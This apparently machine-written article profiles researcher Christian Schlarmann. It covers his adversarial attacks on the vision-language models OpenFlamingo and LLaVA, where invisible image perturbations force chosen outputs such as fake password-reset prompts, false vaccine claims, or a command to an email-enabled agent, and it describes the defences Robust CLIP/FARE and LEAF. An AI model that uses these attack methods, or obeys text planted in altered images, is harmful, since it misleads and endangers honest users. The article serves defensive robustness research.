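# Christian Schlarmann: career and research on the robustness of vision-language models

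## Education and the first study of altered images, 2014–2023

Christian Schlarmann is a machine learning researcher at the University of Tübingen in Germany, where he began a doctorate under Matthias Hein in 2022. He is best known for his work on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. He has shown that an attacker can make such a model write what they want by making changes to an image that are too small to see. In 2024 he and his co-authors published Robust CLIP, a way of training models to resist these attacks.

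Schlarmann started in pure mathematics. He studied for a bachelor's degree at the University of Stuttgart from 2014 to 2018 (he lists ETH Zürich alongside it) and wrote his thesis on the Hitchin–Thorpe inequality, supervised by the geometer Uwe Semmelmann. The inequality applies to closed, oriented four-dimensional spaces that carry an Einstein metric, which is a way of measuring distances that spreads a certain kind of curvature evenly in all directions. If a space $M$ has such a metric, then its Euler characteristic $\chi$ and its signature $\tau$, two whole numbers that describe its overall shape, must satisfy $\chi(M) \ge \tfrac{3}{2}|\tau(M)|$. The University of Stuttgart's page *Uwe Semmelmann* lists the thesis under 2018 by its German title.

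From October 2018 to October 2019, Schlarmann was an intern and working student at Mercedes-Benz in Stuttgart. He worked on predictive maintenance, which uses a machine's data to predict when it will need repair. He trained recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to find anomalies in data from production machines. In 2019 he moved to Tübingen for a master's degree in machine learning, which he finished in 2022 with a thesis under Hein called "Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Out-of-Distribution Detection".

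Hein holds an endowed chair of machine learning and coordinates the university's international master's programme in the subject, according to the University of Tübingen's page *Matthias Hein*. His group's homepage describes its mission as "truly trustworthy" machine learning. This means models that withstand deliberate manipulation, correctly measure their own uncertainty, and make decisions people can explain. The group also helps maintain RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks defences against manipulated inputs. After his master's degree, Schlarmann stayed in the group as a doctoral student. His doctorate is also part of the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems (IMPRS-IS), a doctoral programme that the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems runs with the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen.

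### Adversarial perturbations and the master's thesis

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model fail or give a chosen output. For an image, the attacker works out, pixel by pixel, which changes push the model's output in the wanted direction. Random noise of the same strength usually has little effect on a good image classifier.

Researchers usually define a small change to an image by a radius, written ε, which is the most that any colour value of a pixel may change, as a fraction of its full range. The attacker may replace the image $x$ with any image $z$ for which $\|x-z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where the ∞ means that only the largest single change counts. An ordinary digital photograph stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so at ε = 1/255 a value of 120 can become only 119, 120 or 121, and at ε = 4/255 it can become anything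 from 116 to 124. Each change is small, but the attacker can change every value independently, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them (red, green and blue for each pixel).

The standard defence is adversarial training. In the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), each training step first attacks the model and then trains it on the attacked inputs in place of the originals. As a formula, the training looks for weights $w$ that solve

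$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;w),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $y$ the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of error. The inner maximum is the attacker's job and the outer minimum the defender's. The defence has a price. Clean performance, a model's score on unaltered inputs, often drops while robust performance, its score on attacked inputs, goes up.

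The method in Schlarmann's thesis title addresses a second weakness. A model trained this way resists the attacks used in training but may fail against attacks that are slightly larger or of another kind. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, attribute this to requiring high confidence in the right answer even on attacked inputs, without specifying how confident the model should be beyond the perturbations used in training. In their method, the training target shifts from certainty in the correct class towards equal probability for every class as the perturbation grows. The correct class keeps a weight of $\lambda = (1-\min(1,\|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon))^{\rho}$, plus the equal share that every class receives. With $\rho = 10$, a value that they use, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.001 at half the radius. The trained model then rejects low-confidence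 inputs, with the cut-off set so that it rejects at most 1% of the clean inputs it would have classified correctly.

Out-of-distribution detection, the other half of the title, means recognising inputs that are unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a chair given to a model that knows only animals. Low confidence is a natural signal there too. Hein has argued that researchers should not treat the two problems separately. The German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded his project *Towards everywhere reliable classification* since 2021, and in the DFG's summary of the project he calls the separation "artificial". Schlarmann took up the same programme. In his university profile, he describes working towards models that resist perturbations of familiar data and can also detect unfamiliar kinds of data.

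### CLIP and the models built on it

All of this concerned classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. By 2023 models that could write freely about an image were spreading, and many of them shared a component. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image or the text. Training goes batch by batch. From N images and their N texts one can form N × N pairings, of which only N are real, and the training raises the similarity of the embeddings in the real pairs and lowers it in all the others. (The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, taken as vectors.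 N was 32,768.)

In the resulting common space, a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". This allows zero-shot classification, which sorts images into classes that CLIP never trained on by embedding a text description of each class and picking the one nearest to the image. Radford and colleagues used this method to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, on the ImageNet test without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

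The image encoder is the half of CLIP that is useful for vision-language models. Developers connect the ready-made encoder to a language model and train the connection. In 2026, Malik, Naseer and Khan noted in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that CLIP was still the typical choice.

OpenFlamingo, the first model Schlarmann attacked, follows this design. It is an open replication of Flamingo, a vision-language model whose weights DeepMind did not release. In *OpenFlamingo*, Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) kept the CLIP image encoder and an existing language model unchanged. They mainly trained a module that condenses the encoder's output and a set of cross-attention layers, through which the language model draws on the image while it predicts the next word. The largest version has 9 billion parameters and a cross-attention layer before every fourth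 layer of the language model. It reached on average 89% of the corresponding Flamingo's performance, but for an attacker it mattered more that anyone could download it.

### The attack on OpenFlamingo, August 2023

In August 2023, Schlarmann and Hein asked in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* whether a third party could use altered images to harm honest users. ("Multi-modal foundation models" is their term for a broader class that includes vision-language models.) Most work at the time, including separate studies by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, focused on malicious users, who give a model an altered image to make it break its rules and produce toxic text. Such users don't need to hide the changes from anyone, so Qi and colleagues allowed changes of 16/255 and more, and Carlini and colleagues set no limit.

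When an attacker puts an altered picture on the web and an honest user passes it to a model, the change has to be invisible because the user sees the picture. The user also has good reason to trust the model, which is right about most other pictures, and so may believe an answer that sends them to a fraudulent website or reports an event that never happened. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also studied this third-party case, but they didn't limit the size of the change, so a user could have noticed it. Schlarmann and Hein limited the change to radii of 1/255 and 4/255.

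They ran two kinds of attack. The untargeted attack only tries to make the output worse: it looks for the perturbation that makes a correct caption, written by a human, as improbable as possible. The targeted attack aims at one chosen output and looks for the perturbation that makes that text as probable as possible. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate a probability, so the probability of a whole sentence is a product over its tokens, and its logarithm is a sum. With a single image $q$, a prompt $z$ and a target text $\hat y$ of $m$ tokens, the targeted attack solves

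$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; -\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p\big(\hat y_l \mid \hat y_{<l},\, z,\, q+\delta\big),$$

where $\hat y_{<l}$ stands for the target tokens before the $l$-th. Put the correct caption in place of $\hat y$ and maximise instead of minimising, and this becomes the untargeted attack.

Both are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how each small change to a pixel would raise or lower the sum. The method for using those gradients came from Hein's group. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) had noticed that the usual attack, projected gradient descent, often failed because it takes steps of a fixed size. If that size is badly chosen, the attack misses perturbations that exist, and a weak defence looks strong.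 Their version, APGD, starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have helped, or the best result has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations. For all but two of more than 50 published classifiers, an ensemble of attacks built around APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For OpenFlamingo, Schlarmann and Hein halved the size of APGD's first step, which made the attack stronger.

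Schlarmann and Hein measured the damage to captions with CIDEr, a score that Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed to measure how closely a caption agrees with those that several people wrote for the same image. It counts shared runs of words and gives more weight to rare ones. The worst score is zero and there is no fixed maximum; the best captioning model at the time scored 155.1 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. To illustrate a bad score, Schlarmann and Hein shuffled 1,000 human captions among the images 100 times, which gave an average score of 3.01.

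The main experiments used the 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo, 1,000 samples from each of four datasets, and 500 iterations of APGD. These are the scores for the untargeted attack when the prompt contains no example images (the "zero-shot" setting, a different use of the word from zero-shot classification):

| Dataset and measure | Unaltered images | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
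| Flickr30k captions, CIDEr | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
| OK-VQA questions, accuracy in % | 34.72 | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| VizWiz questions, accuracy in % | 17.94 | 3.05 | 2.06 |

Changing pixels by at most one brightness step cut the COCO score by nearly nine tenths. With four steps, the model's captions scored lower than human captions assigned to images at random. This can happen because the attack pushes the model away from the correct words, while a randomly assigned caption still shares a few of them by chance. Adding four example images with captions to the prompt hardly helped. When the attacker altered only the image to be captioned, the COCO score still fell from 94.56 to 11.30 at the one-step limit.

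The model had described one picture as a herd of horses in a field, but after the attack at 1/255 it produced "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket". Most captions at this radius read as normal English but describe a different photograph. At 4/255 some are incoherent, and one repeats the words "spider web" over and over. A fluent wrong caption is probably worse for an honest user than gibberish, which is easier to recognize as an error.

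When Schlarmann and Hein kept only the largest 60% of the pixel changes and set the rest to zero, the attack still lowered the COCO score to 24.99 at the smaller radius and 3.65 at the larger.

Making a model produce a particular sentence is harder than spoiling its caption. An attack counted as a success only if the model's output contained the target word for word. In the zero-shot setting, "Please reset your password" succeeded in 51.66% of cases at 1/255 and in 100% at 4/255. A longer target, "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination", succeeded in 4.0% at 1/255 and 83.8% at 4/255. When the prompt included four example images that the attacker could also alter, the rates at 1/255 rose to 86.0% and 23.2%, respectively. However, someone who plants an image on the web will seldom control the examples as well.

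The targeted attack's low success rates at 1/255 reflect the computing budget more than the model's robustness. In a separate run on 100 COCO images at the same radius, the attack succeeded in 12% of cases after 100 iterations, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Schlarmann and Hein's computing budget limited the full evaluation to 500 iterations, and they expected better results from longer runs. An attacker preparing a single image could run many more iterations. The untargeted attack needs far fewer, and ten were enough to reduce the CIDEr score in the separate run to 38.57.

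It is less clear how far the results apply to other models. The white-box assumption holds for any model whose weights are public, but not for a commercial service that keeps its weights secret. The experiments covered one model family, though an earlier OpenFlamingo with a different language model had proved similarly vulnerable, which is some evidence that the language model was not the cause. The attacker also had to know the prompt. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), Schlarmann and Hein themselves call it unrealistic to assume that a user will type a specific prompt straight after uploading the picture.

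The attack also depends on the altered image reaching the model unchanged. Malik and colleagues found that applying strong random transformations to the image before the model processes it restores much of an undefended model's performance, provided that the attacker does not know about the transformations. Without such measures, they still reduced the performance of a model with the original CLIP encoder to near zero, which supports the central 2023 result. Attacks of this general kind have since become a field of their own, and a substantial share of them target vision-language models, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

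Schlarmann and Hein published the study in the workshop proceedings of the International Conference on Computer Vision. They worried in particular about news articles that a model writes from pictures and about visually impaired people who rely on a model to describe their surroundings. VizWiz, one of the four datasets, consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. They concluded that every deployed model of this type should have countermeasures against adversarial attacks. Tests on one open model are not enough to support that conclusion by themselves, but it is a reasonable precaution when so many models share an image encoder. They named adversarial training as the most prominent defence but did not try it on OpenFlamingo. Schlarmann's next main paper, Robust CLIP, applied it to the shared encoder.

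## Robust CLIP: a defence built into the image encoder, 2024

Adversarial training of a whole vision-language model takes a lot of compute, and every developer would have to repeat it. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues trained only the CLIP image encoder to resist attacks, so that it could replace the original in existing models. They gave a talk on the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna in July 2024.

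Naman Deep Singh, who shares first authorship with Schlarmann, had also completed a master's degree in Tübingen before starting a doctorate in Hein's group. He works on the robustness of classification, segmentation and vision-language models, according to the University of Tübingen's *Naman-Deep Singh* page. Francesco Croce, who had developed APGD with Hein, finished his doctorate in the group in 2023 and was at EPFL in Lausanne when the paper appeared. He is now an assistant professor at Aalto University and leads research at the ELLIS Institute Finland, according to his account in Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. Hein is the fourth author.

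### TeCoA and its two faults

There was already one method for making CLIP's image encoder robust. Chengzhi Mao and colleagues published TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2023. The survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) credits them with seeing why ordinary adversarial training ruins CLIP's zero-shot classification: it breaks the match between images and text that CLIP learned in its original training. TeCoA therefore uses the text encoder during training. It perturbs an ImageNet picture, then trains the image encoder to place the attacked picture near the text embedding of the correct class and away from those of the other classes. Its loss is

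$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}},$$

where $\phi$ is the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder, $z$ the attacked image, $t_k$ the words "A photo of" followed by the name of class $k$, and $y$ the correct class.

Schlarmann and colleagues identified two faults in TeCoA. One is that its loss depends only on the names of ImageNet's classes, so training can distort the embeddings of everything else. On a dataset of car models, for instance, TeCoA training at a radius of 4/255 reduced CLIP's zero-shot accuracy from 77.9% to 37.9%.

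The other fault is that the loss uses cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings and ignores their length. Training could therefore multiply each image embedding by a different factor without changing the loss. This does no harm in zero-shot classification, which also uses only the angle. But a vision-language model depends on the length as well, because its language model was trained to work with embeddings of the original lengths. Developers could fix this by retraining the part that connects the encoder to the language model, but Schlarmann and colleagues saw no easy fix for the dependence on class names.

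They also measured how far TeCoA's training moves embeddings from those of the original CLIP. On 500 ImageNet pictures without any attack, the mean squared distance was 292.7, about a third of the 903.8 produced by an attack at 4/255 on the original encoder.

### How FARE works

Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), leaves out the class names and uses CLIP's original output as the target. For each training image $x$ it goes through three steps:

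1. The original encoder $\phi_{\text{Org}}$, which never changes, computes the embedding of the unaltered image.
2. An attack looks for the perturbed image $z$ whose embedding, under the encoder in training, lies furthest from that original embedding. It takes ten gradient steps of 1/255 each and stays within the radius.
3. The training adjusts the weights of the new encoder $\phi$ to shrink the squared distance.

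The loss for one image is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The unaltered image is one of the candidates for $z$. If the largest distance is small, the new encoder therefore gives the clean image and every attacked version of it nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean image. The language model needs no retraining because it receives nearly the same embeddings as before. The method also needs no labels, because the original CLIP provides the target, and any collection of images would work. Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair.

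They trained ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP's image encoder used in both OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5, an open model that connects CLIP to the language model Vicuna. Two passes through ImageNet were enough, and took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. (The number of images is only about 0.02% of what CLIP trained on, but each one needs ten attack steps first.) They trained one version at a radius of 2/255 (FARE-2) and another at 4/255 (FARE-4), as well as TeCoA-2 and TeCoA-4 at the same radii.

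CLIP's image encoder produces one list of numbers for the whole picture and further lists for its parts. FARE's loss covers only the whole-picture list, while LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use all the lists. A small loss therefore does not strictly guarantee that these models receive input similar to what they were trained on. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including the other lists in the loss, but this took more memory and brought no improvement.

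For zero-shot classification they proved a guarantee. If the fine-tuned encoder $\phi_{\text{FT}}$ stays close to the original, then so do the similarities between an image and any text $t$:

$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \min\!\Big(\tfrac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2},\tfrac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\Big)\,\big\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2 .$$

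As an example with invented numbers, suppose both embeddings of a dog photograph have length 10 and lie 0.5 apart. The similarity to any text can then change by at most 2/10 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the similarity to "a photo of a dog" was 0.30, it is now at least 0.20. Another class that was at 0.05 can reach at most 0.15, so the answer stays "dog", but a class that was at 0.25 could overtake it. The theorem holds for any text, including classes that ImageNet lacks, a guarantee that TeCoA's loss could not offer. How much accuracy remains still depends on how small the training makes the distance. For FARE-4, the mean squared distance was 47.6 on clean images and 81.9 under attack, compared with 292.7 and 335.0 for TeCoA-4.

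### Results

For the main test, Schlarmann and colleagues swapped the encoders into LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo and changed nothing else. The tasks were two captioning datasets, scored with CIDEr, and two sets of questions about images, scored by accuracy. These are LLaVA's averages over the four:

| Image encoder | Unaltered images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
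| TeCoA-2 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE-2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA-4 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE-4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The averages mix CIDEr scores with percentages, so they are useful for little beyond ranking the encoders. FARE leads TeCoA mostly in clean performance, where FARE-4 is 9.8 points ahead, compared with 2.3 under attack at 4/255. FARE-4 scores 11.2 points lower than plain CLIP on unaltered images, and an attack at 4/255 reduces that score by about three fifths. TeCoA does better in a few cases. TeCoA-4 scores slightly higher on attacked questions from the VQAv2 dataset (31.7% against 30.5%), and in OpenFlamingo TeCoA-2 beats FARE-2 at the larger radius, 13.3 to 11.9.

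These scores would have been much higher under the 2023 attack. The new version starts with quick runs at low numerical precision against several correct captions or answers, then uses slower, more precise runs only on the images where the quick ones failed. In a comparison at 4/255 on OpenFlamingo with FARE-4, the old attack reduced the COCO captioning score to 55.6, and the new one reduced it to 21.7. The new attack took 40 minutes on average, compared with about five hours for the old one.

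Schlarmann and colleagues had to train their own TeCoA encoders because Mao and colleagues had not trained one of this size. They had chosen their training settings using FARE, which could have put TeCoA at a disadvantage and made FARE look better than it was. To check, they used the same settings to train a smaller TeCoA encoder and compared it with the one Mao and colleagues had released. Accuracy rose from 54.6% to 70.3% on unaltered ImageNet pictures and from 35.8% to 53.2% on adversarially altered ones (at 1/255). *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) later adopted these settings for TeCoA too.

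In zero-shot classification, averaged over 13 datasets, the original CLIP scored 73.1% on clean images, FARE-4 61.1% and TeCoA-4 54.2%. Under attack at radius 4/255, CLIP dropped to zero, while FARE-4 kept 32.4% and TeCoA-4 31.9%, nearly a tie. Among the versions trained at the smaller radius, TeCoA-2 did better at 4/255, with 27.0% against 20.5% for FARE-2. TeCoA also did better on ImageNet, whose labels it trained on, with 44.3% for TeCoA-4 and 33.3% for FARE-4 at 4/255. FARE's clean accuracy dropped severely on some datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it fell to 18.3% from CLIP's 62.6%.

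Another test, POPE, measures hallucination with questions about whether a given object is in the picture. LLaVA's mean F1 score (which combines how many of its "yes" answers are right with how many of the objects present it finds) was 84.5 with CLIP, 76.3 with FARE-4 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4. LLaVA therefore hallucinated less with FARE than with TeCoA, but more than with the original CLIP encoder, so Schlarmann and colleagues' statement that FARE lowers hallucination is true only in comparison with TeCoA. In a jailbreak test, which used images altered to make a model comply with harmful requests, both robust encoders reduced harmful answers, though they call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

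The experiments also show that the 2023 attack can work on a model it was not made for. Images altered at 4/255 to fool OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's COCO score to 25.5, even though the two models share only the image encoder. An attacker may therefore not need a model's weights if its encoder is public. When LLaVA used FARE-2 as its encoder instead, it scored 115.9 on the same images, about as high as on unaltered ones.

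### Are hidden attacks "no longer possible"?

In the abstract, Schlarmann and colleagues state that hidden attacks on users by a third party "are no longer possible" once the robust encoder replaces the original. They base this on a test of targeted attacks on LLaVA-1.5 7B, with six target texts and 25 images for each. The texts included a false stock market warning, a link to a website and a command that would make an AI agent with email access send a message. The attacker knew the weights of the whole model, including the robust encoder, and ran 10,000 iterations of APGD. According to the code page for *Robust CLIP*, that takes about two hours per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

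All 150 attacks succeeded against the original encoder at both 2/255 and 4/255, while none succeeded against FARE-4. TeCoA-4 also resisted every attack, but LLaVA's captions were worse. FARE-2 resisted every attack at 2/255, but three of the 150 succeeded at 4/255, so the paper's own results fully support the claim only for the encoders trained at the larger radius. The number of iterations mattered here as well. After only 500, the attack on the undefended model at 2/255 had succeeded in 59.3% of cases, so a test that short would have overstated a defence's robustness.

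Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, repeated the test with five other texts and 20 images for each, and FARE-4 again resisted every attack at 4/255. However, Malik and colleagues found that targeted attacks on FARE largely succeeded again at 8/255. This does not quite refute the abstract, which concerns hidden attacks, because Schlarmann and colleagues say that an attentive user might already notice the changes at 4/255, and those at 8/255 are twice as large. But many people do not look closely at the pictures they pass to a model, so they might miss even the larger changes.

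The test shows that a method which had worked every time against LLaVA stopped working at the radii tried once one component was swapped. "No longer possible" is too strong, because zero successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and someone may yet find a better attack, as happened for the untargeted case between 2023 and 2024. As in 2023, only a word-for-word match counted as a success, so captions that were wrong in other ways counted as failed attacks, and the untargeted results show that attackers can still cause many such errors.

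### Later comparisons and criticism

Like FARE, AdPO changes only the image encoder and trains on ImageNet without labels. During training, however, Liu and colleagues attach a small language model to the encoder. They train the encoder to make the model's own description of the clean picture more probable and its description of the attacked picture less probable, and to make the model give the good description when shown the attacked picture. In LLaVA, the version trained at 4/255 averages about 68.7 on unaltered images and 28.6 under attack at 4/255, compared with 65.0 and 26.3 for FARE-4 on the same four tasks. FARE-4 is slightly better at answering questions about text in attacked images (10.9% against 10.1%), and both withstood the targeted attacks. FARE's squared distance is therefore probably not the best training signal for a replacement encoder, although it is simpler and needs no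 language model.

*Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports 23.84% higher robust accuracy than FARE on zero-shot classification, but 3.41% lower clean accuracy. Little of that advantage carries over to LLaVA. In Liu and colleagues' comparison at matching radii, the method scored 41.8 on attacked COCO captions, against 40.9 for FARE-4, and scored lower than FARE-4 on clean ones.

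Malik and colleagues argue that keeping embeddings close to CLIP's limits robustness. They trained LLaVA afresh with an encoder of the same size that had been adversarially trained on image-text pairs from the web, at a far larger scale than ImageNet. Under a strong attack at 8/255, their model's average captioning score was 41.57 CIDEr, compared with 13.03 for FARE-4, and its accuracy on questions was 25.92%, compared with 14.19%. FARE-4 was trained at half that radius, but this does not explain the gap, because their model also led on captions, by 81.5 to 55.0, under a simpler attack at 4/255. It was also better on unaltered images.

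It is less clear that closeness to CLIP is the cause. The models being compared also differ in the encoder's training data, the scale of that training and the training of LLaVA. Malik and colleagues also built a LLaVA around an encoder trained for robustness on ImageNet alone, with no connection to CLIP. It did worse than FARE-4, with a captioning score of 7.26, but its encoder was smaller, so this test doesn't isolate the cause either. Malik and colleagues call large-scale adversarial training on images and text the critical factor.

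FARE was also meant for a different situation, in which someone already runs a model built on CLIP. Hein's group describes it on the University of Tübingen website as a "plug-and-play replacement" for CLIP. Users can download a file of about 1.1 gigabytes and swap it in, whereas Malik and colleagues' best results require retraining the vision-language model. For a developer who is about to train a new model anyway, those results are a good reason to start from a different encoder.

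Robust CLIP has also been criticised for its performance on images that nobody has attacked. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, an April 2026 audit by Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, tested 22 models on naturally difficult images and found that robust CLIP did worse than plain CLIP in most cases. Its accuracy was 34.17% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, and 31.6% on RTA-100, which shows objects with misleading labels stuck to them.

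Jia and colleagues group four FARE encoders with two TeCoA encoders, so these figures do not show how much of the loss is due to FARE. They also mostly tested encoders with added components, not complete vision-language models. The finding is still plausible, because FARE-4 had already lost 12 points of zero-shot accuracy on ordinary datasets, and nothing in its training objective could make it better than CLIP at reading difficult pictures. For example, if CLIP mistakes a labelled apple for the thing named on the label, FARE's training target contains the same mistake.

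FARE remains a standard point of comparison. In October 2026, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* used it as the example of methods that preserve CLIP's features, alongside methods that preserve its predictions or both features and predictions. Schlarmann and colleagues had acknowledged that FARE protects only the image input, and Schlarmann later co-wrote a paper on a robust text encoder.

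## Joint papers and work for OpenAI, 2023–2025

Schlarmann worked on five joint papers between late 2024 and the end of 2025. He was first author of one, shared first authorship of another and was second author of the other three. One of the five deals with a weakness that remained because FARE did not change CLIP's text encoder: a wrong letter in a search query or an image prompt could still change its embedding a lot. Schlarmann also worked for OpenAI as a freelancer from September 2023 to March 2025.

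### LEAF, a robust text encoder

Elias Abad Rocamora of EPFL led the work on the text encoder, and Schlarmann was the second of six authors. The paper appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

A vision-language model such as LLaVA uses only the image encoder from CLIP, so a better text encoder does not improve it. But the image generator Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder to process prompts, search tools use it to match queries to pictures, and people who build datasets use it to filter out unwanted images.

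Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, kept FARE's objective of staying close to CLIP's original embeddings and applied it to sentences. A radius makes no sense for text, because a letter cannot change by a small fraction. They used the Levenshtein distance instead, which counts how many single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. For a sentence $S$ and a limit of $k$ changes, the loss is

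$$L(\theta,S) = \max_{S' \in \mathcal{C}(S),\; d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S') \le k} \big\|f_\theta(S') - f_{\text{CLIP}}(S)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original text encoder, $f_\theta$ the one in training and $\mathcal{C}(S)$ the set of sentences the attacker may use. They trained with $k = 1$.

Changing one letter can turn "cat" into "hat", and a good encoder should distinguish the two. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore used the set $\mathcal{C}(S)$ to rule out changes that create a new English word. Without this rule, training reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 74.7% to 65.5%, probably because the encoder learned to ignore differences between real words. With the rule, the final model's accuracy was 72.6%.

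Training also needs a fast attack, since it has to attack every sentence at every step. An earlier method by Abad Rocamora, called Charmer, tries more candidates the longer the sentence is, which makes it slow on a batch of sentences. The new method, LEAF (Levenshtein efficient adversarial finetuning), tries a fixed number $\rho$ at each of two steps:

1. It puts a space at $\rho$ random positions, one at a time, and keeps the position where this moves the embedding furthest from its target.
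2. It tries $\rho$ random characters at that position and keeps the most damaging one.

With $\rho = 50$, attacking 128 sentences took 3.2 seconds, compared with 15.2 for the fastest version of Charmer and 118 for the slowest. A small CLIP model trained with LEAF scored 59.8% under attack, compared with 60.2% when trained with either version of Charmer. Much of the benefit comes from training on any typos, even random ones. With $\rho = 1$, where the attack is one random change, training still raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 at $\rho = 50$.

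The main classification test used ImageNet pictures, attacked at 2/255, and AG-News, a set of news texts that the model has to sort by topic, attacked by changing one character. These are the accuracies in % for ViT-L/14, the encoder size used in the 2024 paper:

| Robust encoders | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, unaltered | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
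| Image (FARE) | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Text (LEAF) | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| Both | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

FARE did not help against altered text, nor did LEAF against altered images. Changing one character does less harm than attacking an image, which reduces undefended CLIP's score to zero. After four character changes, however, the models without LEAF also scored close to zero on AG-News, while the LEAF model scored highest at every number of changes up to five. This test was harsher than the training because it allowed changes that create new words. LEAF also helped larger CLIP models, but they ended up no more robust than the smaller one. With both encoders replaced, the two larger versions scored 53.3% and 46.3% on attacked news texts.

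To test retrieval, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used 1,000 COCO captions as search queries and altered them to resemble an unrelated sentence, such as "This is an image of a pyramid". With two characters changed, the original ViT-L/14 ranked the right picture first for 30.7% of queries and the robust version for 40.2%. On unaltered queries, the two scored almost the same, at 49.1% and 48.7%. The drop on unaltered queries was larger for ViT-g/14, from 60.6% to 56.0%.

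They also put the new text encoders into Stable Diffusion XL and used another CLIP model to measure how well each generated picture matched the original caption. When one or more characters in the caption were changed, the match was better with LEAF. They show the first five COCO captions as examples, each with two characters changed. The standard generator produced completely different pictures for two of them. With the robust encoders, all five pictures resembled the originals, though one had the wrong number of objects.

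As a side effect, LEAF makes more of a sentence recoverable from its embedding. For ViT-L/14, Abad Rocamora and colleagues recovered 46.4% of the words from the robust encoder's embeddings and 34.4% from the original's, mostly in the wrong order. They consider this a gain in interpretability, but it would be a drawback for anyone who stores embeddings to keep the texts private.

LEAF mainly protects against typos, deliberate or not. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out attacks that swap whole words, because these often change a sentence's meaning. They also trained the two encoders separately and did not test an attacker who alters an image and a text together.

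### Robust encoders as a measure of similarity

Schlarmann, Croce and Singh shared first authorship of *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), with Hein as the fourth author. The paper is about a different use for robust image encoders, in perceptual metrics, which are formulas that estimate how alike two images look to a person. Comparing pixels works badly because a slight shift of the camera changes most of them, though a viewer hardly notices. The cosine similarity of two CLIP embeddings works better, but an attacker can manipulate it. The researchers tested whether FARE and TeCoA encoders would fix this, and published the work at SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

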